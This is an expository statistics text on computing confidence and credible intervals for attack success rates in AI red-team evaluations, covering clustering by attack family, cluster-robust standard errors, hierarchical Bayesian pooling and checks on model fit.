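The Bayesian alternative uses the Beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. If the prior for $\theta$ is $\mathrm{Beta}(a,b)$, the posterior is

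$$\theta\mid x\;\sim\;\mathrm{Beta}(a+x,\;b+n-x)$$

and the 95% credible interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. Setting $a=b=1$ gives the flat prior. The Jeffreys prior, $a=b=\tfrac12$, puts more weight near 0 and 1. Here are the intervals for three of the families:

| Family | Wald | Wilson | Beta, flat prior | Beta, Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0 of 20) | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16.1% | 0.1% to 16.1% | 0% to 11.7% |
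| B (1 of 20) | −4.6% to 14.6% | 0.9% to 23.6% | 1.2% to 23.8% | 0.5% to 21.1% |
| F (10 of 20) | 28.1% to 71.9% | 29.9% to 70.1% | 29.8% to 70.2% | 29.3% to 70.7% |

The methods differ most on family A, since the choice of prior matters most when an attack has never succeeded.

Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for samples of 40 or fewer. For larger samples they suggest the simpler Agresti-Coull interval, which at the 95% level amounts to adding two successes and two failures to the data and then applying the Wald formula. They advise against the Clopper-Pearson "exact" interval unless a study must guarantee at least 95% coverage, because it is usually wider than necessary. The Wilson interval's coverage can fall well below 95% when the true rate is very low. If the true rate is just under 0.9% and the team makes 20 attempts, a single success produces an interval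 that excludes that rate, and coverage drops to about 84%.

### Simulated evaluations of 3 to 100 questions

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested these intervals on small simulated evaluations of language models. They drew 100 true success rates evenly from 0 to 1 and, for each rate, generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They counted how often each interval contained the true rate.

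With 100 independent questions, the 95% interval based on the CLT contained the true value 92.5% of the time, and it did so less often with smaller samples. The bootstrap, which resamples the data many times and takes the middle 95% of the resulting averages, also did poorly. It cannot help with family A, because resampling 20 failures always gives 20 failures. The Wilson interval and the Beta interval with a flat prior stayed close to their stated coverage at all four sample sizes, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either for independent questions.

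The Beta interval had an advantage in this test because the simulation drew true rates from the same flat distribution that the interval uses as its prior, which guarantees correct coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the test with other distributions, including one centred near 17%, which is closer to typical red-team results. The credible intervals were then too wide in small samples, which is safer than being too narrow, and the excess width shrank quickly as the sample grew.

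Bowyer and colleagues also simulated comparisons between two models. When the models answered different questions, the usual CLT interval for the difference had coverage far below its target in small samples. They recommend drawing values from each model's Beta posterior and subtracting one from the other. The share of draws in which one model has the higher rate estimates the probability that its true rate is higher, given the data and the prior.

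The data are paired if both models answered the same prompts, as when a red team reruns its prompts after a fix. Prompts that break one model tend to break the other, so analysing the difference prompt by prompt removes much of the shared variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates that pairing cuts the variance of the difference by a third in an example where the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the paired CLT interval still contained the true difference less often than its stated level when samples were small. They recommend a Bayesian model that includes the correlation, or separate Beta posteriors for the two models, which are simpler but usually give wider intervals.

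### Clustering and the design effect

If the analyst treats all 120 attempts in the worked dataset as independent, these repairs barely change the interval for the overall ASR. The Wald interval runs from 13% to 27% and the Wilson interval from 14% to 28%. Both understate the uncertainty about attacks in general, because the attempts are clustered by family.

The intraclass correlation $\rho$ measures the strength of the clustering. It is the correlation between two attempts from the same family, or equivalently the share of the total variance that comes from differences between families. Suppose each family has $m$ attempts, each with variance $\sigma^2$. The variance of a family's total is the sum of the $m$ variances plus a covariance of $\rho\sigma^2$ for each of the $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs:

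$$m\sigma^2+m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2=m\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho]$$

If the attempts were independent, the variance would be only $m\sigma^2$. The factor in brackets, $1+(m-1)\rho$, is the design effect. Dividing the number of attempts by it gives the effective sample size, which equals the number of attempts when $\rho$ is 0 and falls to the number of families when $\rho$ is 1.

Even a small correlation can produce a large design effect when clusters are large. If $\rho$ is 0.05, the design effect is 1.2 for families of five attempts and almost 6 for families of 100.

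Social scientists have long used clustered standard errors to deal with this, and Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, recommended them for language model evaluations. Miller treats the questions in an evaluation as a sample from a larger population of possible questions, drawn in groups, such as several questions about one passage. To apply the formula to $n$ questions, the analyst takes each score's deviation from the overall average and adds up the deviations within each cluster $c$ to get a total $D_c$. The standard error is then

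$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}$$

If the scores in a cluster are mostly on the same side of the average, their deviations add up to a large total, which raises the standard error, whereas mixed deviations largely cancel. The formula does not require equal cluster sizes or a separate estimate of $\rho$.

Miller calculated standard errors with and without clustering for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times as large as the unclustered one on DROP, a reading comprehension test, and 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which contains the same mathematics problems in several languages. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.10 times as large, so the amount by which ignoring clusters understates uncertainty varies a lot between benchmarks.

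*EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of illegal behaviour by AI agents, uses Miller's formula. Its 600 requests are variations on 60 originals, and each original with its variations forms a cluster. The benchmark runs each request ten times and averages the results before computing the standard error. Repeated responses to one request also form a cluster, so counting them separately would exaggerate the sample size.

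### The worked dataset with clusters

The six families have equal numbers of attempts, so the overall ASR is the average of their six rates (0%, 5%, 15%, 20%, 30% and 50%). The standard deviation of those rates is 18.2 points, and the standard error of their average is $18.2/\sqrt6$, or 7.4 points. Because six values give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, the multiplier is 2.57 instead of 1.96, from the t-distribution with 5 degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of families). The 95% interval is 20% ± 19 points, or about 1% to 39%.

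Treating the attempts as independent gave a standard error of 3.65 points. The design effect is the squared ratio of the two standard errors:

$$\left(\frac{7.42}{3.65}\right)^2\approx 4.1,\qquad \rho\approx\frac{4.1-1}{20-1}\approx 0.16,\qquad \frac{120}{4.1}\approx 29$$

So the 120 attempts carry about as much information on the average family as 29 independent ones. More attempts on the same six families would barely help, because as $m$ grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of families divided by $\rho$, which is about 36 here. A narrower interval therefore requires more families.

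### Too few clusters

For the worked dataset, Miller's formula gives a standard error of 6.8 points and, with his multiplier of 1.96, an interval of 7% to 33%. This interval is much better than 13% to 27% but still too narrow, for two reasons.

One problem is that the variance formula is biased downward. It measures each family's deviation from the observed average, which is calculated from the same six families, so the deviations come out slightly too small. With $G$ clusters of equal size, the estimated variance is on average $(G-1)/G$ of the true variance, or five-sixths with six families. Pesaran and Xie (2026), in *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections*, derive the bias for regressions with clusters of any size and show that, relative to the true variance, it shrinks in proportion to $1/G$.

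The usual error bars also fail because the standard error is itself a noisy estimate. If family rates followed a normal distribution, a 95% interval for their standard deviation would run from about 11 to 45 points. If the six sampled families happened to have similar rates, the interval for the average would be short even if that average was wrong. Under the same normal assumption, Miller's interval would contain the true average about 87% of the time with six families. Correcting the bias but keeping the multiplier of 1.96 would raise this only to 89%.

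Both problems are negligible in Miller's benchmarks, which have hundreds of clusters. But MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists, reject the idea of a safe minimum number of clusters, because the standard method can be fairly reliable with 20 in favourable cases and unreliable with 200 in unfavourable ones. The worst cases involve clusters of very different sizes. In one simulation they cite, one of 201 clusters held half the data, and a test that should reject a true hypothesis 5% of the time did so almost 50% of the time. A red team that takes half its prompts from one popular jailbreak template would have data like this.

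The simplest correction multiplies the variance by $G/(G-1)$ and uses the t-distribution with $G-1$ degrees of freedom. For the worked dataset, this gives the same 1% to 39% interval as the six family averages. The jackknife leaves out one cluster at a time, recomputes the estimate, and builds the variance from the changes. It gives the same standard error of 7.4 points here because the families are equal in size, but MacKinnon and colleagues report that it tends to be more reliable when clusters are unequal. Pesaran and Xie propose a correction whose remaining bias shrinks with $1/G^2$. It performs about as well as the best existing methods in their simulations, but it can produce a negative variance when there are very few clusters.

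MacKinnon and colleagues recommend the wild cluster bootstrap as a routine check. To test whether the true average could be, for example, 10%, the analyst computes each attempt's deviation from 10%, flips the signs of all deviations in randomly chosen families, and recalculates the test statistic. Repeating this many times shows how large the statistic would get by chance if the average were 10%. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) reports this check for an experiment with 22 clusters. The p-value rose from 0.0002 to 0.0018, but the conclusion did not change.

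With six families there are only 64 ways to flip the signs, so the method is crude. In the worked dataset, it rejects a proposed average at the 5% level only if all six observed rates lie on the same side of it. The 95% interval is therefore 0% to 50%, the full range of the observed rates. Pesaran and Xie cite work showing that a finer set of random weights improves the method when there are 12 or fewer clusters.

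Like the Wald interval, the t-interval is symmetric, and its lower limit would have been negative if the families had varied slightly more. Putting the effective sample size into the Wilson formula avoids this. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) tested this approach in simulations with several texts per person. The Wilson interval covered the truth about 95% of the time once it accounted for both the effective sample size and the limited number of clusters, compared with about 92% for a bootstrap that ignored the grouping. For the worked dataset, using an effective sample size of 29 in place of 120 and a critical value of 2.57 in place of 1.96 gives an interval of about 7% to 44%.

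| Method | 95% interval for the average ASR |
|---|---|
| Wald, all attempts independent | 13% to 27% |
| Miller's clustered formula | 7% to 33% |
| Six family averages, t-distribution | 1% to 39% |
| Wilson, effective sample size and t multiplier | 7% to 44% |
| Wild cluster bootstrap with sign flips | 0% to 50% |

The last three intervals differ because, with only six families, the results depend heavily on each method's assumptions. All three are much wider than the interval that treats attempts as independent.

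### Evidence from simulated and real clusters

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated clustered questions. Each cluster $t$ had its own success rate, drawn from

$$\theta_t\sim\mathrm{Beta}\big(d\theta,\;d(1-\theta)\big)$$

where $\theta$ is the overall rate and $d$ controls how similar the clusters are. In this model $\rho$ equals $1/(1+d)$. Neither the simple CLT interval nor Miller's clustered version reached its stated coverage in small samples. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian analysis based on this same clustered model did so at every sample size, and they recommend it for clustered data. It continued to work well when they drew the overall rates from distributions that did not match its prior. They did not test the t-distribution or the other few-cluster corrections on the clustered data, so the results show that Miller's formula is inadequate for small samples but not that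 only a Bayesian model will do.

Their Gamma(1,1) prior for $d$ is also worth checking before applying it to attack families. It implies a median $\rho$ of about 0.6 and a less than 1% chance of values as low as the worked dataset's 0.16. With only six families, that prior would noticeably widen the interval.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of clustering on real evaluation results. One test used GSM-Symbolic, a set of math problems made by filling templates with different names and numbers. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and compared a small model's score on them with its score on the whole pool. The score's standard deviation was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten problems each. The simple 95% interval was about as wide in both cases, so its coverage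 fell to 51% with ten templates.

A cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole templates, raised coverage to only 85%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software repositories, the same method had 53% coverage with two repositories and 0% with one. Every resample of a single repository returns the same data, so the interval has no width.

Qiu proposes estimating $\rho$ from other data, such as a pilot study or earlier systems' results, and multiplying the width of the simple interval by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage to 93–98% on the concentrated samples. A red team with few families could similarly estimate $\rho$ from the results of earlier attacks. But $\rho$ was about 0.74 for the templates and typically 0.03 for the repositories, and it varied among systems tested on the same tasks. A value from a different kind of attack or target could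 therefore be badly wrong.

### When a simple interval is enough

The Wilson or Beta interval is enough if the attempts are independent, for example when each prompt uses a different strategy and the team tries it once. It also suits a claim about a single family whose prompts do not fall into smaller groups. Family F's interval of 30% to 70% needs no adjustment for the other five families. With a few hundred independent attempts and a rate not close to 0% or 100%, the Wald interval is nearly the same.

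A simple interval can also be enough for clustered data if the claim concerns only the families tested. Suppose the red team wants the average ASR for new prompts from these six families, weighted equally. The differences between families are part of what the team is measuring, so only the variation within families contributes error. The standard error is about 3.3 points, slightly below the 3.65 from the simple formula, so 13% to 27% is a reasonable interval for this claim. The wider interval of 1% to 39% is for the average over all families like these, and it assumes that the six are a fair sample of them.

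Weak clustering makes little difference either. With 20 attempts per family and a $\rho$ of 0.01, the correct interval is only 9% wider than the simple one. But a handful of families is too few to establish that clustering is weak. In the worked dataset, a standard approximate 95% interval for $\rho$ runs from about 0.04 to 0.58, so the effective sample size could be anywhere from 10 to 70. Family labels can also miss some of the dependence, since prompts from different families may have very similar wording.

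## How partial pooling works

The intervals so far were either for each attack family separately or for an average over all six. A red team usually wants a rate for every family, including those it has barely tested, and results from the other families can help estimate those rates.

Complete pooling gives all families the same rate. The worked dataset has 24 successes in 120 attempts, so family A (0 of 20) and family F (10 of 20) both get 20%. The no-pooling approach estimates each family's rate from its own attempts, which puts A at 0% and F at 50%. Partial pooling treats the families' true rates as draws from a common distribution, estimates that distribution from all the data, and moves each family's estimate part of the way toward the overall rate.

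How far partial pooling moves a group's estimate toward the average depends on how much data the group has. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, show this with an infant health programme that ran at eight sites. They refitted their model after cutting one site's sample from 138 children to 30, and again after raising it to 300 by resampling. The pull on that site's estimate changed drastically, and it was stronger when the site's own result was less certain.

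### The weighted average

For counts of successes, the simplest version combines a Beta distribution with a binomial one. Let family $k$ have true rate $\theta_k$ and $y_k$ successes in $n_k$ attempts:

$$\theta_k\sim\mathrm{Beta}\big(\kappa\varphi,\;\kappa(1-\varphi)\big),\qquad y_k\sim\mathrm{Binomial}(n_k,\theta_k)$$

Here $\varphi$ is the average rate in the population of families. The standard deviation of the family rates is $\sqrt{\varphi(1-\varphi)/(\kappa+1)}$, so a larger $\kappa$ means the families are more alike. Bowyer and colleagues simulated clusters from the same distribution, with $d$ in place of $\kappa$, so the intraclass correlation is again $1/(1+\kappa)$.

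If $\varphi$ and $\kappa$ are known, the population serves as an ordinary Beta prior, with $a=\kappa\varphi$ and $b=\kappa(1-\varphi)$. The mean of family $k$'s posterior is

$$\frac{y_k+\kappa\varphi}{n_k+\kappa}=\frac{n_k}{n_k+\kappa}\cdot\frac{y_k}{n_k}+\frac{\kappa}{n_k+\kappa}\cdot\varphi$$

The estimate is a weighted average of the family's own rate, with weight $n_k/(n_k+\kappa)$, and the overall rate $\varphi$. This is equivalent to adding $\kappa$ attempts with a success rate of $\varphi$ to the family's data.

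For the worked dataset, we use a Beta(1,4) population, which means $\varphi=20\%$ and $\kappa=5$. Its standard deviation is about 16 percentage points. That suits the data, because the six observed rates have a standard deviation of 18 points, or about 16 after subtracting sampling noise. Each family has 20 attempts, so its own rate gets a weight of $20/25$, or 80%.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
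| Raw rate | 0% | 5% | 15% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Partially pooled | 4% | 8% | 16% | 20% | 28% | 44% |
| 95% credible interval | 0–14% | 1–21% | 5–32% | 7–37% | 13–47% | 26–63% |

With 20 attempts each, the changes are modest. Family F's interval was 30% to 70% when estimated on its own and is now slightly lower and narrower.

Pooling changes the estimate more for a family with few attempts. Suppose the team tries a new family five times and has no successes. The weight on the family's own rate is $5/10$, so the estimate is 10%, with an interval from 0% to 34%. The new family ranks above family B (8%) despite its lower raw rate, because five failures are weaker evidence of safety than 19 failures and one success.

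Efron and Morris (1975) found the same reordering in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, where they reanalysed data on toxoplasmosis infection from 5,171 people in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest raw rate, 29% above what its age distribution would predict, also had the least precise estimate. After pooling, it was only 3.5% above the prediction and ranked twelfth. The city with the second-highest raw rate had a much more precise estimate, which fell only from 21% to 19% above the prediction, so it ranked first after pooling.

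### Testing pooled estimates against later results

Efron and Morris tested pooling on baseball data, where predictions could be checked against later results. They took the batting averages of 18 major league players after their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season, which ranged from .156 to .400, and predicted each player's average over the rest of the season. An at-bat resembles an attack attempt in that it ends in success (a hit) or failure.

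The total squared error of the raw averages was 17.56, on a scale that equalises the sampling noise. Moving every player about 79% of the way toward the group average reduced it to 5.01. The pooled estimate was closer to the later result than the raw average was for 15 of the 18 players.

A tutorial from Stan, an open-source project for fitting Bayesian models, compares more methods on the same players, scoring each by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the later results, so higher is better. No pooling scored −97.2 and complete pooling −74.7. Two partial-pooling models, a Beta-binomial model and one on another scale, scored −74.3 and −71.6. Partial pooling barely improved on giving everyone the same average because professional batters are much alike and 45 at-bats are too few to reveal much about their differences. Attack families usually differ more. In the worked dataset, the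 six results are about 60 times as probable under the Beta(1,4) population as under a single shared rate of 20%.

### Estimating the population as well

The table above assumes the Beta(1,4) population distribution is known. In practice, the analyst must estimate $\varphi$ and $\kappa$ from the same few families. Using only the best estimates in the formula would treat them as exact and make the intervals too narrow.

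A full Bayesian fit gives $\varphi$ and $\kappa$ their own priors and estimates them together with the family rates. Each plausible pair of values produces a set of weighted averages like the one in the table. The model averages over these sets, giving more weight to pairs that fit the data better. Each family's interval, and any prediction for a family the team has not tried, therefore includes uncertainty about the population. Even if the population were known exactly, the 95% range for a seventh, untested family would be 1% to 60%.

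Six families are too few to estimate $\kappa$ precisely. With the overall rate held at 20%, the data are only about 2.5 times as probable with $\kappa=5$ as with $\kappa=20$, and an approximate 95% interval for $\kappa$ runs from 1.3 to about 40. Across that interval, the weight on a family's own data falls from 94% to a third, and the estimate for family F falls from 48% to 30%. Adding families narrows the interval slowly. In the Stan tutorial, data on 18 players with 45 at-bats each still gave an 80% interval for $\kappa$ of about 25 to 211.

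Relying on one best estimate of the variance between groups can be misleading. A well-known set of experiments measured the effect of coaching for the SAT, a US college admission test, in eight high schools. Gelman and colleagues report that the most likely value for the variance between schools is zero, and using that value would mean complete pooling. The full analysis instead averages over all plausible values, which gives pooled estimates from 5 to 11 points, compared with raw effects from −3 to 28.

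### A logistic model for real red-team data

The Beta-binomial model has one kind of group. Real red-team data also contain several target models, prompts within families, and raters who differ in strictness. Analysts usually handle these together by modelling the log-odds of success, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A probability of 20% has log-odds of about −1.4, and 50% has log-odds of 0. Log-odds can take any value, so the analyst can add up effects without producing a probability below 0 or above 1.

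For prompt $i$ from family $f$, sent to target model $j$ and scored by rater $r$, the model is

$$\log\frac{p_{ijr}}{1-p_{ijr}}=\alpha_j+u_f+v_i+w_r+t_{ij}$$

where $p_{ijr}$ is the probability that the rater marks the response as a success. This table gives one invented case:

| Term | Meaning | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha_j$ | How vulnerable target model $j$ is on average | −1.4 |
| $u_f$ | How well attack family $f$ works compared with other families | +0.9 |
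| $v_i$ | How well prompt $i$ works compared with others in its family | −0.3 |
| $w_r$ | How lenient rater $r$ is | +0.4 |
| $t_{ij}$ | How much better or worse prompt $i$ works on this target than the other terms predict | −0.8 |
| Sum | | −1.2 |

Log-odds of −1.2 correspond to a probability of about 23%. A one-unit increase in log-odds changes the probability by different amounts depending on the starting point. It raises 20% to 40%, but 2% to only 5%.

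Each $u_f$, $v_i$, $w_r$ and $t_{ij}$ is a random effect, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. Each kind of effect has its own standard deviation, estimated from the data, so families, prompts and raters are partially pooled separately. If the raters are nearly interchangeable, their effects shrink toward zero while the families stay far apart. The target models usually get separate, unpooled parameters because there are few of them and comparing them is often the purpose of the study.

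Statisticians call terms such as $u_f$ random intercepts, because they raise or lower a group's baseline. A random slope lets the effect of some change differ between groups. In the infant health study, each site had its own average test score (an intercept) and its own programme effect (a slope). In red teaming, the change might be a switch from one target model to another, and $t_{ij}$ lets the effect of that switch differ from prompt to prompt. A similar term can let the effect differ between families, which makes sense if a developer has trained one target to resist role-play but not encoding tricks.

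Leaving out $t_{ij}$ forces every prompt to keep the same relative difficulty on every target. The best prompt against one model would then also be the best against all the others, which is implausible when attackers tune prompts to a particular model. In the invented example, dropping the term would raise the predicted probability from 23% to 40%.

Leaving out the prompt-by-target term also makes comparisons between targets look too certain. When two targets are tested on the same $I$ prompts, each prompt's general difficulty cancels out of the difference between them, but the prompt-by-target effects remain and add a variance of $2\sigma_t^2/I$ to the average difference in log-odds, where $\sigma_t$ is their standard deviation. With 20 prompts and $\sigma_t=1$, this variance alone gives a margin of error of about 0.6, roughly the gap between success rates of 20% and 31%. Repeating the same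 prompts a thousand times would not reduce it. A statistical model without the term would count the repeats as independent evidence and give a far smaller margin.

Gelman and colleagues encountered a related problem when they modelled eight cognitive tests at the eight infant health sites. The estimated effects showed a similar pattern across sites on every test. They point out that this similarity reflects an assumption of the model, and that adding site-by-test interactions would relax that assumption.

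The extra term requires repeated attempts with the same prompt on the same target. As with the effect of the prompt itself, one response isn't enough to separate a lasting mismatch between prompt and target from chance. A study with several responses per prompt and several raters per response also needs a term for the response, because a response's peculiarities affect every rater's score of it.

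### Priors on the spread between groups

Every standard deviation in the model needs a prior. The choice of prior can noticeably change the results when there are five or ten groups, but it hardly matters with hundreds, because the data then determine the spread.

Using the same 120 attempts from the worked dataset, two priors for $\kappa$ give estimates for family F that differ by about 10 percentage points. The Stan tutorial's prior is proportional to $\kappa^{-2.5}$ above 1. It puts half its probability below 1.6, which favors large differences between families. With the overall rate held at 20%, it gives an estimate of about 46% for F. A uniform prior on $\kappa$ from 0 to 100 puts most of its probability on values that make families similar, even though it may seem neutral, and gives an estimate of about 36%.

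In the logistic model, the prior applies to a standard deviation $\sigma$ on the log-odds scale. The analyst can judge the prior by translating values of $\sigma$ into success rates. Suppose a typical family succeeds 20% of the time. If $\sigma$ is 0.1, then 95% of families have rates between 17% and 23%. If $\sigma$ is 1, the range is 3% to 64%. If $\sigma$ is 5, more than half of all families succeed less than 5% or more than 95% of the time. A prior with much weight at 5 or above is therefore a strong and rather odd assumption about attacks, even if the analyst meant it to be vague.

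Statisticians long used an inverse-gamma prior for the variance between groups because it made the calculations easy. Gelman (2006) used an example in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* to show that supposedly uninformative versions of this prior cause serious problems. With few groups, the data often cannot rule out a spread close to zero, where the result depends heavily on an arbitrary setting of the prior. Gelman recommended a uniform prior on the standard deviation or, when there are few groups, a half-t distribution, which is the positive half of a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails.

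Polson and Scott (2012), in *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter*, argued for the half-Cauchy, which is the half-t with one degree of freedom, as the default. A 2018 post on Gelman's blog, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation*, favours a tighter prior, the half-normal with a scale of 1. On the log-odds scale, the two differ mainly in the tail. A half-Cauchy with a scale of 1 gives a 13% probability to values of $\sigma$ above 5, while the half-normal gives almost none. For attack families, the half-normal seems the better starting point.

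*Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021) describes why an analyst might choose a prior that favours small spreads, since wrongly inferring large differences between groups can be harmful. In red teaming, missing a large difference is usually worse, and such a prior makes this more likely by pulling the estimate for a dangerous family toward the average. With a handful of families, an analyst should fit the model under two or three reasonable priors and report how far the estimates move.

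### Fitting the model and checking the fit

When $\varphi$ and $\kappa$ are unknown, or the model has several kinds of random effect, no simple formula gives the posterior. Analysts approximate it with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), an algorithm that moves repeatedly from one set of parameter values to another so that, in the long run, it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The analyst discards the values from a warm-up period and treats the rest as a sample from the posterior. Family F's estimated rate is the average of its sampled rates, and the probability that F is the most effective family is the share of samples in which it has the highest rate.

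The Stan tutorial ran four chains of 5,000 steps, discarded half of each as warm-up and kept 10,000 draws. Several things can show that such a run failed:

- The chains disagree. A statistic called $\hat R$ compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, and it should be very close to 1.
- Successive draws are so alike that they amount to only a few independent ones. Software reports this number as an effective sample size, which here counts draws from the posterior, not attack attempts.
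- The program reports divergent transitions, meaning that its steps were too coarse for part of the posterior. The draws may then under-represent that part.

Hierarchical models are prone to divergences when groups have little data. When the spread $\sigma$ is near zero, all group effects must lie close to the average, so the region the algorithm has to explore narrows into a funnel. The tutorial's log-odds model of the baseball data had 87 divergences, and its 10,000 draws gave only as much information about $\sigma$ as 236 independent draws would.

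The usual remedy is to rewrite each group effect as $\sigma z$, where $z$ has a standard normal distribution. This "non-centred" form describes the same model but lets the algorithm explore $z$ and $\sigma$ almost separately. With this change and smaller steps, the effective number of draws for $\sigma$ rose to 3,634. The estimate of $\sigma$ stayed at 0.17, so the first run's estimate was about right, but nobody could have known that from the first run alone.

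MCMC can be slow for large models. In *Amortized Bayesian Inference on Multilevel Models of Arbitrary Structure*, Habermann, Radev and colleagues (2026) train neural networks on simulated datasets. The trained networks can then fit a new dataset nearly instantly. They tested the method on three models, including one with crossed effects for images and annotators and another with more than 6,500 parameters, and the results closely matched Stan's. A single small red-team study would gain little from this method, because MCMC already handles data of that size quickly.

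A run can pass all these technical checks and still fit a bad model. A posterior predictive check tests for this by simulating new datasets from the fitted model and comparing them with the real one. The worked dataset contains a family with no successes and another with ten. If every family had a true rate of 20%, fewer than one simulated study in 1,000 would contain both a family with none and a family with at least ten. If the true rates instead followed the Beta(1,4) population distribution, about 28% would. The check therefore rules out complete pooling but gives no reason to reject partial pooling.

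The result of a check depends on the feature chosen. Both models would have passed a check on the overall ASR, since both reproduce 20% on average. For red-team data, useful features include the highest family rate, the number of families with no successes, and how often the same prompt succeeds on two different targets. The last can reveal a missing prompt-by-target term.

### When pooling hides a dangerous family

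Partial pooling lowers the estimates for the most successful attacks, which are the ones a red team most needs to find. Family F's estimate drops only from 50% to 44%, and there is still a 93% probability that its true rate is above 30%. But if a new family succeeds in four of its first five attempts, pooling with the Beta(1,4) population lowers its estimate from 80% to 50%, which is 30 percentage points too low if the attack really works 80% of the time.

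The baseball data include an example of this. Efron and Morris deliberately included Roberto Clemente, whom they knew from other seasons to be an exceptional hitter. He batted .400 at first and .346 for the rest of the season. Pooling gave an estimate of .290, which was further from .346 than his raw average was. In theory, pooling can make the expected squared error for one member of a group of $k$ as much as $k/4$ times as large, even though it reduces the total error. Efron and Morris acknowledge that statisticians had resisted the method partly because they mistrusted total squared error as a measure. A red team has good reason to mistrust it too, because underrating one dangerous attack can do more harm than slightly misjudging five weak ones.

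To address this, Efron and Morris limited how far pooling could move any estimate. One version put Clemente at .334 and reduced the total error further, to about 4.5. But the limit also keeps estimates close to misleading results. Thurman Munson started at .178 and then batted .316. The limited version estimated .233 for him, which was worse than the .244 from full pooling. The data from the first 45 at-bats could not show that Clemente's average was mostly skill and Munson's mostly bad luck.

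Modern models get a similar effect by replacing the normal distribution of group effects with a heavier-tailed one, such as Student's t. Under a normal distribution, a family far from all the others is nearly impossible, so the model pulls its estimate strongly toward theirs. A heavy-tailed distribution allows for occasional extremes, so a distant family with enough data keeps an estimate close to its observed rate. Six or ten families are too few to estimate how heavy the tails should be, so the analyst has to choose. Even the choice of scale matters. In the Stan tutorial, Clemente's estimate was .32 with a Beta distribution for the population and .29 with a normal distribution on the log-odds scale.

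Information about the groups can improve the estimates more than choosing a different distribution. Suppose families A to C are encoding tricks and D to F are role-play attacks. Each family's estimate can then move toward the average for its type, which is 6.7% for encoding and 33.3% for role-play. With the same 80% weight on each family's own data, the estimate for family F becomes 47% instead of 44%, and the estimate for family A becomes 1% instead of 4%. The team has to record the types before testing, because any set of rates can be sorted into a high group and a low group afterward.

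Reports should show raw counts beside the pooled estimates. A safety team that reads "four of five, estimated at 50%, with a 95% interval from 21% to 79%" can see that the attack deserves more testing, which it could not see from the 50% alone. For making a decision, the probability that a family's rate exceeds some danger level is often more useful than the estimate.

### Groups that could be swapped

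Partial pooling assumes that the groups are exchangeable. This means that before seeing the results, the analyst has no reason to expect a higher rate from one group than from another, so swapping their labels would change nothing. The groups' rates may still turn out to be very different. Habermann and colleagues call exchangeability the defining assumption of a multilevel model.

Red teams often have reason to expect some attacks to work better than others. They may test a new attack because early signs suggested that it works, and compare it with old jailbreaks that developers have already trained against. Pooling the new attack toward the old ones would then understate its risk. Gelman and colleagues argue that the model should include this kind of knowledge. In their analysis of the eight cognitive tests, they included the child's age at testing and whether the test measured verbal skills,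 and assumed exchangeability only for the remaining differences. They also warn against treating a complicated design as one long list of groups. For example, the 120 combinations of five outcomes, three treatments, two sexes and four racial groups are not exchangeable.

Partial pooling can reduce error even when the assumption of a common population is false. Efron and Morris work with an estimator that James and Stein published in 1961. For three or more normally distributed measurements with equal, known variances, it has a lower expected total squared error than the raw values, whatever the true values are. This guarantee covers only the total, so the estimate for an attack unlike the rest can still be worse than its raw value.

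### Many comparisons

Six families form 15 pairs, and a team that tests every pair at the 5% level may find a "significant" difference by chance alone. Classical corrections such as Bonferroni require stronger evidence for each comparison as the number of comparisons grows, so they miss more real differences.

Gelman and colleagues argue that a hierarchical model usually makes such corrections unnecessary. Pooling brings the estimates closer together faster than it narrows their intervals. In a simple model with normal distributions, it multiplies the z-score of each comparison (the difference divided by its standard error) by

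$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma_y^2/\sigma_\theta^2}}$$

where $\sigma_y$ is the sampling error of each group's estimate and $\sigma_\theta$ is the spread of the true values. When the true differences are small compared with the noise, the factor is close to zero and few comparisons remain significant.

They tested this with 1,000 simulations based on the eight SAT coaching experiments. When the true effects had a standard deviation of 5 points, classical analysis without corrections found at least one significant difference in 47% of simulations, and only 63% of its significant comparisons had the right sign. The hierarchical model found at least one in 5% of simulations, and 89% of its significant comparisons had the right sign. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the sign was right in 86% of the classical analysis's significant comparisons and 96% of the hierarchical model's. The hierarchical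 model was more reliable because it classified fewer comparisons as significant, 3% against 12% for the classical analysis.

*Should we be concerned about multiple comparisons in hierarchical Bayesian models?* (Ogle, Peltier and colleagues, 2019) found that hierarchical models sometimes need adjustment for multiple comparisons, although *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework for AI evaluations, states that they need none. Ogle and colleagues simulated 201,600 datasets with 5, 10 or 20 groups, made some pairs of groups exactly equal, and counted how often a 95% credible interval wrongly indicated a difference. Stronger pooling reduced these false alarms but missed more real differences. When pooling was weak to moderate, even slightly unequal group sizes could push the chance of at least one false alarm above 5%.

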